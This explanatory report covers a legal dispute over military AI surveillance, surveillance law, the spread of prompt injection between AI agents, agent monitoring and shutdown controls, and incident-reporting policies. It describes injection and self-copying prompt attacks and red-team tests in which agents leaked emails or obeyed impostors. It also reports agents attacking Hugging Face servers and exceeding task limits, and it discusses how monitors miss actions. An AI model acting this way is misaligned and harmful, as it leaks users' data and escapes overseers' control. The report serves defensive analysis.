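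On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

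The department hasn't softened its position. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The two restrictions in Judge Lin's account would not support so broad a complaint. He also said the department was not using Claude for war activities.

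Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to search purchased records about Americans. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the public only weakly, because the restriction exists only in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the department uses the model.

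### The security case and the civil-liberties reply

The case for this kind of monitoring is that people who plan attacks leave traces in separate places, and investigators may not connect them in time. One record might show a chemical purchase, another a van rental, and a third repeated visits to a railway station. Advertisers and foreign companies can buy many of the same records, so it seems odd to deny them to the agency responsible for preventing attacks. AI might even protect privacy in one respect, if it searched the records and showed officers only the few that mattered.

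The record of earlier programmes supports targeted monitoring much better than bulk collection. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reviewed one programme of each kind. It found that the surveillance of particular foreigners abroad had produced valuable intelligence about terrorism. But it found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Language models can extract more from such records than analysts could then, so the second finding might not hold today. A government that uses this argument to justify bulk collection should be able to show some results.

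Civil-liberties groups reply that an advertiser can't arrest anyone, and that an agency with a real suspect can usually get the records by showing a judge its reasons. Their objection is strongest when an agency has no suspect yet and searches the records to find one. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil-liberties organisations ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

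The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed Judge Lin's ruling, but in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) it objects to letting the military and a few company executives settle the limits of surveillance in private negotiations. It wants Congress to write those limits into law. A statute would also answer part of the Pentagon's complaint, because it would bind every supplier equally and no company would need a veto.

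### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. It bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime, and using faces or other biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may not identify people by their faces in public in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

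The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a European version of the Anthropic dispute. It is also less strict about identifying people from recordings than in real time. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who took part. Civil-liberties lawyers argued that this broke the Act, but the ban on real-time identification may not cover police who analyse the footage a week later.

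Most of these prohibitions concern faces, bodies and official decisions, and none covers matching a pseudonymous account to its owner by the content of its posts. European data protection law does cover it, because information about an identifiable person is personal data even under a made-up name, and anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. But that rule is hard to enforce against an anonymous stalker who can do the matching for $4.

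In the United States, whether an agency needs a warrant for location data may depend on whether it demands the data or buys it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a person's past location records from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for location data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Montana closed it for its state and local authorities in 2025.

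| Practice | European Union | United States, federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database | Banned by the AI Act | No general ban |
| Live face recognition by police in public | Banned, with exceptions for serious cases | No specific statute |
| Purchase of location records by the authorities | Data protection law applies to police, but national security is largely left to member states | No general requirement for a warrant |
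| Matching pseudonymous posts to a person | Not banned by the AI Act, but needs a legal basis under data protection law | No general privacy statute |

American law is stricter about selling location data to foreign buyers than to domestic ones. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred brokers from selling precise location records for more than 1,000 American devices to China and several other countries, though brokers may still be allowed to sell the same records to the FBI.

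## How a compromise spreads from system to system

An agent that holds private records is worth attacking, and attackers may be able to get the records without breaking into any system. They can plant text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may take the text as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent can write to other agents, it may pass the planted text on to them, which can compromise them too.

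### Why an agent may obey a web page

Most software keeps instructions separate from data, so a spreadsheet can display a command typed into a cell without running it. But a language model receives its owner's request, the text of a web page and the output of a tool as one stream of text. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, traces many attacks to this mixing of instructions and data. Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, not a fixable bug. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which works often but not always.

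The harm depends on what a misled agent can do. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that read untrusted text, have access to private data and can send information out. The freight company's agent does all three, since it reads news about the port, holds customers' contracts and emails hauliers. Planted text on a news page could lead it to email the contracts to a stranger. Its owner could reduce this risk by removing its access to the contracts or to email, but can't simply cut off the outside text, because a monitoring agent exists to read it.

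Companies have found this weakness in widely used products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's private data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

### Four routes between systems

A compromise spreads most directly through messages between agents. The survey gives a hypothetical example in which AI agents defend a company's network. The agent that detects attacks reads text planted in a log and passes an alarming report to the agent that analyses them. A third agent then shuts down far more of the network than it should. Identity checks would not prevent this, because every message comes from the agent named as its sender.

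Saved notes and shared documents let a compromise last longer. An agent that copies a planted instruction into its memory may follow it weeks later, after the original page is gone. One edit to a shared document can also reach every agent that consults it, including agents that join later. Cleaning up therefore requires finding the copies as well as deleting the original.

Add-on software can compromise agents that never contact each other. OpenClaw's users can extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions and programs. In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills in a public directory and reported that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. An update can also make a harmless add-on harmful, long after its users have stopped checking it.

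A compromise can spread through borrowed permissions, when an attacker uses access that was legitimately granted to someone else. In August 2025, thieves stole the access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Salesforce's systems treated the requests as coming from a tool the customers had approved, so the thieves didn't have to fool an AI model.

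### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number. Here it is the average number of further systems that one compromised system compromises:

R = c × p

where c is the number of systems it contacts and p is the chance that a contact compromises the recipient. With 20 contacts and a 10% chance, R is 2. One compromised agent leads to two more, those two lead to four, and the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new cases. If the agents read their messages at 30-minute heartbeats, each generation takes an average of 15 minutes and all ten take about two and a half hours. Over open connections they could take minutes.

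If half of the systems are immune, only ten of the 20 contacts can succeed, so R falls to 1 and the number of new cases stops growing. In general, defenders need to protect a share of 1 − 1/R of the systems, which is 50% when R starts at 2 and 80% when it starts at 5. When R is below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) cases, including itself, so at R = 0.5 the average outbreak has two cases.

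Even with R = 2, about 18% of outbreaks would die out by chance because the first few agents passed nothing on. A failed attempt in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

### Why hubs make spread easier

Real networks are much less even than this. Suppose 99% of agents have 10 contacts each and 1% are hubs with 1,000. The average is still about 20, but half of all connections now lead to a hub. A compromise therefore tends to reach a hub early, and the hub passes it to a great many others. In a large network with otherwise random connections,

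R = p × (mean of k² − mean of k) / mean of k,

where k is an agent's number of contacts. The subtraction leaves out the contact that the compromise came from. With p at 10%, R is about 51 in this example. A compromise can grow whenever p exceeds about 0.2%, compared with about 5% when every agent has 20 contacts. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that this threshold practically vanishes in very large networks with extreme enough hubs.

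Defenders can use the same arithmetic if they know where the hubs are. Protecting only the hubs, 1% of the agents, would bring R down to about 0.45, while protecting half of the agents at random would leave it at about 25. The hubs might be a popular message board, a common add-on or the company that supplies the model.

### Where the disease model misleads

The formula assumes that the outcome of each contact is independent of the others, but copies of one model tend to respond alike. An average chance of 10% could mean that every agent is slightly vulnerable, or that one agent in ten always obeys the planted text and the rest never do. In the second case, the spread ends once all the vulnerable agents have been compromised. But if those agents all work for one company and mostly contact each other, R inside the company could be close to 20.

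Growth also slows when contacts overlap. Ten generations at R = 2 would produce 2,047 cases in total, more than the 1,200 agents that joined OpenAI's unapproved message board in July 2026.

Another difference is that attackers and defenders can both intervene quickly. An attacker can rewrite planted text that has stopped working, whereas a virus adapts only through chance mutations. A model's provider can change the model or switch it off for every customer within hours, but a health ministry can't act on a whole population in this way. Recovery also doesn't make an agent immune, since it may find the planted text again in its own notes.

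### Self-spreading prompts in 2024

In 2024, several teams built prompts that copy themselves. *Here Comes the AI Worm*, by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, describes one that targets AI email assistants. In their laboratory, an email containing the prompt led an assistant to leak personal data and copy the prompt into its own messages, which carried it to the next assistant. The researchers named the prompt Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988.

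In *Agent Smith*, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs. One manipulated picture in a single agent's memory spread to almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds, close to the 20 rounds needed to reach a million at the fastest rate pairing allows, doubling every round. However, the agents were all copies of one model, and the researchers had designed them to exchange pictures. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that planted text could copy itself along a chain of agents with different jobs.

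These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, in networks the researchers built themselves. The experiments showed that prompts can spread on their own, but not how far a prompt would spread among agents whose owners use different models, filters and permissions.

### The "Agents of Chaos" tests

In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested six OpenClaw agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. The team encouraged the agents to set up email accounts, and the agents talked to people and one another on two Discord chat servers. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches.

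In one test, a researcher used a shared document to steer Ash, an agent the researcher did not own. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later additions led Ash to try to talk other agents into shutting down, to remove people from the server and to send emails without permission. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues do not report that the second agent followed the document, so the test showed only a possible way for the compromise to spread.

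| What the researchers tried | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A stranger asked for the owner's recent emails | Handed over a list of 124 and later the text of nine |
| A stranger asked for a social security number in an email | Refused, but forwarded the whole email with the number in it |
| An impostor took the owner's display name | Refused in the same channel, but obeyed in a new private one and deleted its memory files |
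| An impostor reported an invented emergency about a named man | Emailed the accusation to its contacts |
| A stranger asked it to broadcast planted instructions to other agents | Decoded the hidden text and refused |

The refusal in the last row is encouraging, because a worm spreads only if agents pass it on. But this was only one agent's response to particular attempts. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

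Agents also used their links to warn each other. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and only Mira agreed. When the two discussed it, Doug pointed out that the researcher was making the same requests of both, and Mira decided to refuse them in future. In another test, though, the two reinforced each other's reliance on a poor check. Someone emailed them that their owner's Discord account had been stolen, and they concluded that it hadn't by asking that same account.

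Some problems spread without any planted text. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, but one of the agents also set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often they occur, so nobody can calculate p from their results. Their testers could also change tactics after each refusal. A self-spreading prompt would have to succeed without such changes, unless another agent made them.

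### Worms outside the laboratory

The best-documented recent worm, Shai-Hulud, spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages, soon more than 500 in all. It combined add-on software with borrowed permissions, and needed neither prompt injection nor a language model to spread.

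AI can help people build such programs. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help develop a demonstration worm for the messaging service WeChat. It could take over an account, read private messages and spread to the owner's contacts without a click. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 likewise relied on exposed credentials and software flaws. The evidence so far suggests that skilled use of ordinary security weaknesses is a more immediate danger than prompts that copy themselves.

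### The race after a flaw becomes public

Attackers who monitor events gain a particular advantage when a software company publishes a repair, known as a patch, because they can use the announcement to find the flaw that customers need to fix. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. The victims were vulnerable because they had not installed a patch that Microsoft had offered for six months, not because they lacked information.

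Attackers have since become much faster. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Organisations are still slow to repair flaws. Verizon reported in 2025 that they took a median of 32 days to fix those in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about 54% of them.

An agent subscribed to these announcements could start work within seconds, for attackers or defenders. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a flaw and a company needs 32 to patch it. The company is then exposed for 27 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 31 days. If agents also cut the company's time to five days, it falls to four. Defenders can therefore save more time than attackers, but only if they can install patches as quickly as agents can write them.

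AI systems can already write many patches. In an August 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. Installation of patches has not kept pace. 24 Канал's *Кібератаки, ШІ чи випадковість* reports that Microsoft issued 1,400 security patches in October 2026, up from 170 a year earlier. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites specialists who say that AI models find flaws faster than companies can safely fix them.

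Installing patches in a hurry also carries risk. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, a company that installed 170 would have a 16% chance of at least one outage, and one that installed 1,400 would have a 75% chance. No company needs every Microsoft patch, so each faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

Nobody has properly measured whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Attackers probably have the advantage against hospitals and factories that depend on old equipment. Defenders do better in cloud services, where one company can repair a flaw for all its customers at once.

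### Amodei's botnet forecast

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under common control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6–12 months (by March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet and of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He adds that the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal nobody had given them, even though doing so left them somewhat worse off. He concludes from this that agents with similar motives and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe.

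The July attack supports the concern about motives better than the claim about scale. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Sabin notes that OpenAI had also switched off the agents' safety classifiers for the test. By comparison, the Mirai botnet of 2016 controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak, and the White House estimated the damage from the NotPetya attack of 2017 at about $10 billion.

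Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, replies in effect that a swarm could do many billions of dollars of damage without taking over the whole internet, by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. This argument about hubs makes severe damage much more plausible than a total takeover.

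Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that agents need a capable model, whereas an ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices at little expense. Companies can cut off a commercial model, and an attacker who uses an open one has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this dependence a leash that defenders never had on earlier botnets.

The need for computing power may limit agents less than it seems, because a hijacked camera doesn't need to run its own model. A thousand agents could each direct a thousand devices. At an assumed $10 an hour each, the agents would cost $240,000 a day, which is too much for most criminals but not for a government. Agents might also steal computing power or, like those in July, run on their developer's machines. But to persist, a swarm would need computing power that nobody could switch off, and the Hugging Face attack did not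 show that agents can secure it.

No such botnet was known as of late November 2026. Amodei is still concerned enough that he proposed laws on testing and the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His forecast is hard to refute because a swarm could be capable of a takeover without attempting one. Researchers could test it better by measuring how many separately defended networks a group of agents can compromise and keep control of in a closed environment.

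### The outages of November 2026

Two months after the forecast, a series of failures made some people think it was coming true. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network on 17 November. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* explains that social media posts had predicted a global cyber attack for that date, so people already had an explanation that seemed to connect the failures.

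Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin added to the speculation by telling Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", or superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that he also said he was 98% certain the incidents were not cyber attacks.

A failure can also spread from machine to machine without an attacker or planted text, as it did in a Microsoft outage. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, Microsoft traced the outage in a preliminary report to a defect it had introduced in July. About 14% of the affected servers' capacity was already out of use when a routine switch sent them more traffic. As servers failed, the system moved their traffic to the others, until more than 80% had stopped responding. With 80% of the servers gone, each remaining server would have to carry five times its normal load.

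The FAA's old equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Such traffic could easily look like an attack or a runaway agent. Investigators focused on a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a router. The FAA's administrator said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though his staff had not yet found the root cause.

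Coincidence can explain the timing. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that a typical 30-day period has about five major outages, and that the 30 days to mid-November had only three. If outages occur independently at the typical rate, any six-day period has about an 8% chance of three or more, so such a cluster would occur about five times a year. Americans filed nearly 6 million problem reports on the tracking site Downdetector that week, the most in a year, but a few failures at very large companies would produce that many.

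AI may still have played an indirect part. AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) attributes the outages to ageing equipment and the rush to install patches. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit the two best-explained cases very well, since one began with a defect from July and the other with a router. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI.

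Attribution would be difficult even if an agent were responsible. A log can show which account sent a command, but a person, a simple script and an AI agent can all use the same account. Investigators often depend on the company that failed, which may not want to admit a security breach. In July even OpenAI needed days to connect its own agents with an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. A denial within a day means that investigators have found no sign of an agent so far. The technical explanations for November are stronger than such a denial because they describe a mechanism that other engineers can check.

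### How well the technical defences work

Developers can try to separate data from instructions by labelling outside text or training a model to ignore commands in it, but these defences work poorly against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although in their original evaluations the majority had let almost no attacks through.

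A stronger method is to prevent the model that reads outside text from using tools. In CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a plan before it sees any outside text. A second model reads that text, and ordinary software checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action. The revised version completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

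That is a small loss for tasks whose steps a user can specify in advance. Monitoring is harder because the agent has to choose its response after it learns what has happened. The freight company could write a short list of permitted responses and let the reading model pass on only a port's name, its status and a reopening date. This would stop an attacker from giving the agent orders, because a date can't contain a command, but the attacker could still supply a false date.

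Narrow permissions limit the damage when separation fails. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should normally have no more than two of three powers in one session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. The rule would have stopped several of the leaks in *Agents of Chaos*, where strangers could write to agents that held private emails and could send them out. But waiting for approval slows an agent down, and a manager who receives a hundred requests a day may approve them without reading them.

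Segmentation divides a network into parts with few connections between them. If it cuts an agent's contacts from 20 to five, and the chance of compromising each contact stays at 10%, R falls from 2 to 0.5. The FAA did something similar after the fact when it blocked the two suspect sites, which helped to stabilise the rest of its network. Segmentation is less effective when every part uses the same add-on or model, because a compromise of the supplier reaches every part directly.

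Separating a network into segments can also block warnings. If Doug and Mira had been on separate networks, Mira would not have received Doug's warning and would have kept moving files for the researcher. Companies can let some warnings through in a fixed format, such as a malicious file's digital fingerprint, because software can check it without interpreting text. Doug's warning would not have fit such a format because it was an argument about a person's behaviour, which an agent has to read and interpret.

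## Which controls exist for networks of agents

Technical defences let some attacks through, and agents can do harm without any attacker. When either happens, someone has to find out which agent acted, stop it and establish who is responsible. This requires information about who uses which agents, where, how and why, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls "visibility". The paper assesses three ways to obtain it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Because all three affect privacy and the concentration of power, it does not recommend adopting them immediately.

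The deployer, the company that operates an agent and serves it to users, is best placed to run all three controls because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through its systems. But anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model, and then there is no separate deployer. That leaves controls to the compute provider, which rents out hardware, and the tool provider, such as a booking website that the agent uses.

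### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a checkable mark that ties an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. Chan and colleagues compare it to a watermark in an AI-generated picture, but an identifier can accompany everything an agent does, including a purchase. The deployer would normally issue it and the tool provider would check it. The identifier would at least show that a website's visitor is an agent, and it could also state the agent's owner and permissions.

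Partial forms of agent identification are already in use. A2A lets companies sign their agent cards, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites since 2025. Neither helps with an agent whose owner leaves the identifier out. If 70% of agents carried one, both agents would have one in only 49% of random encounters (0.7²). Agents can also lack a link to a person, as most of Moltbook's registered agents do.

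Agents can also start other agents. Chan and colleagues noted that nobody had a method for telling when an agent had created a sub-agent, so a harmful sub-agent might carry its parent's identifier or none.

### Real-time monitoring

A monitor reviews an agent's actions as they happen and can stop the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The agent does not wait for the monitor to review each action, so it could finish a quick transfer before the monitor reacts. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

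People can't check every action that a monitor flags in a large network. Suppose a million agents each take 100 consequential actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000. Reviewers would face 10,000 false flags a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 100 people working full time.

Each deployer sees only its own agents, so it can miss a plan whose steps look harmless separately. In decentralised use, the owner can switch the monitor off. A compute provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses but often can't tell what the agents are doing, and a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and heard repeated calls for more guidance.

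### Activity logs

An activity log stores an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls for later review. It is most useful for detecting harm that builds up slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires a company's staff over many years and whose bias may be visible only across all its decisions. The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face also relied on stored transcripts.

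Records matter more for AI than for most software because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. A model can respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a workshop with more than 400 participants.

Whoever keeps a log can also rewrite it. Software can make this detectable by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an entry means the later fingerprints no longer match. The keeper could still recalculate those fingerprints without being detected, unless an outsider already holds a copy of the latest one. This doesn't help if there is no log, and a person who runs an agent at home may not keep one.

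### One ruined shipment in three settings

How well these measures work depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or agents interact without a common authority.

Suppose the freight company has a refrigerated container of insulin worth €400,000 on its way to the port. A monitoring agent reports the closure, a planning agent diverts the container, and a booking agent reserves storage at the next port. The planning agent does not tell the booking agent that the container needs electricity, so the booking agent chooses a space without a socket and the insulin spoils.

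If the freight company owns all three agents, it can read every log and find the missing detail. It may struggle to blame one agent, because the booking agent could have asked and the planning agent could have checked the result, but the company is responsible to the drug maker either way. The company can also prevent a repeat with what Reid and colleagues call a structured handoff. The planning agent would have to fill in a form with a refrigeration field, and the booking agent would stop if the field were empty.

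In the second setting, a data company owns the monitoring agent, a freight company owns the planning agent and a warehouse owns the booking agent, and all three belong to one online marketplace. Each company has part of the record and a reason to keep it private. The warehouse can say that it carried out a valid order, and the freight company can say that the customs papers mentioned insulin. The parties are known, but they may argue for years about who should pay.

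Divided responsibility also weakens the incentive to prevent the loss. If one diversion in 400 ended this way, the expected loss would be €1,000 per diversion, and a single owner would pay €500 for an extra check. If three companies expected to split the loss evenly, each would save only about €333 from the check, so none would pay for it alone. The marketplace could fix this with a rule that whoever accepts a container bears the loss.

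In the third setting, the planning agent reads about the closure in an anonymous post and hires an unknown agent to arrange storage. That agent passes the job to another, which then disappears. The freight company's log shows nothing after its own request. The drug maker can still claim against the freight company under their contract, but the freight company can't find anyone to share the loss.

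| | One owner | Several owners under common rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the logs cover** | Every step | One part each, unless the marketplace keeps a joint record | The company's own steps |
| **Who can stop an agent** | The owner | The agent's owner, or the marketplace by excluding it | The agent's owner, if anyone can find them |
| **What may stay unknown** | Which agent caused the loss | Who has to pay | Who took part |

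Most companies seem to be in the first setting so far. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that few deliberately connect their agents to one another. But a company can leave this setting without noticing, for example if a customer starts sending an agent to its help desk, because the system then includes an agent that the company does not govern.

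### Rate limits and revoked credentials

A rate limit caps what an agent can do in a given time. The damage before somebody steps in can't exceed the permitted rate multiplied by the delay, so an agent that may spend €2,000 an hour and malfunctions for five hours can waste at most €10,000. The limit has to apply to the owner, because an owner could otherwise get 50 allowances by starting 50 agents. Enforcing this again requires identifiers. A limit can also hurt honest customers when they most need the service, such as on the night the port closes and everyone needs lorries.

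Revocation cancels the credentials that give an agent access to other systems. It often works better than switching off one machine, because an agent may be active in several connected services at once. But if an access token lasts an hour and services accept it without contacting the issuer, it remains usable for an average of 30 minutes after revocation. Checking with the issuer every time avoids this delay, but then a failure at the issuer would lock out every agent.

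The owner also needs to know which credentials an agent holds. In July, OpenAI's agents used login details they had found, which would still have worked if OpenAI had cancelled only the credentials it had issued. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list such credentials in advance and to work out what they can isolate without breaking their operations.

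### Emergency shutdown

A shutdown stops a model or a whole group of agents, including those doing useful work. Suppose a provider runs a million agents, each worth €2 an hour to its owner. Stopping them all for six hours would cost the owners €12 million. If identifiers let the provider stop only the 10,000 agents that might be involved, the cost would be €120,000. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) similarly warns that an organisation that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary.

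Some losses are harder to price. Hospitals could lose outbreak alerts and companies could lose warnings of cyber attacks, perhaps during the very event that prompted the shutdown. Customers may also rush to rival services. If a provider with 40% of the market stopped and all its customers moved, its rivals' load would rise by two thirds. When service returns, a million agents could try to catch up at once, so the provider would need to restart them in stages.

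In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A legal technology firm sued, and the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The withdrawal shows how one order can interrupt many services, although it was not a response to runaway agents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

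A kill switch works best when one company controls the model. If the model is open, people all over the world may have copies that no company can recall. Cloud companies could close the accounts of known offenders, but agents on private machines would keep running.

### OpenAI's reporting policy

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains six reports and a voluntary policy for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

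The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI's policy therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about. A long investigation may be reasonable, but OpenAI could still publish a short notice first.

Two of the six reports concern links between agents. In one case, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, agents put files on a public hosting site although their task allowed only local files. OpenAI cautions that the reports don't show how often such incidents happen.

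OpenAI says it did not disclose the German wiki episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The new policy is an improvement because it covers behaviour that falls short of a security breach, but OpenAI still decides what the public learns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company as saying that no industry-wide standard exists and that it hopes its policy will be a first step towards one.

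### The American government's voluntary practices

A month later, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly issued more detailed guidance. Its title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

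NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Some would have directly hindered the July attack. The document advises operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, allow network access only to listed addresses where possible, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. It also advises them to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the operators' security.

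The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three agencies recommend shutdown policies for failed or tampered monitors as well as misbehaving agents. Before restarting anything, operators should preserve the evidence and check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also ask for reports on incidents and near-misses and, where appropriate, public disclosure as early as feasible. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, but compliance is voluntary.

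The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operator's limits. Actions an attacker causes through prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not control incidents, though they may still be ordinary cybersecurity incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

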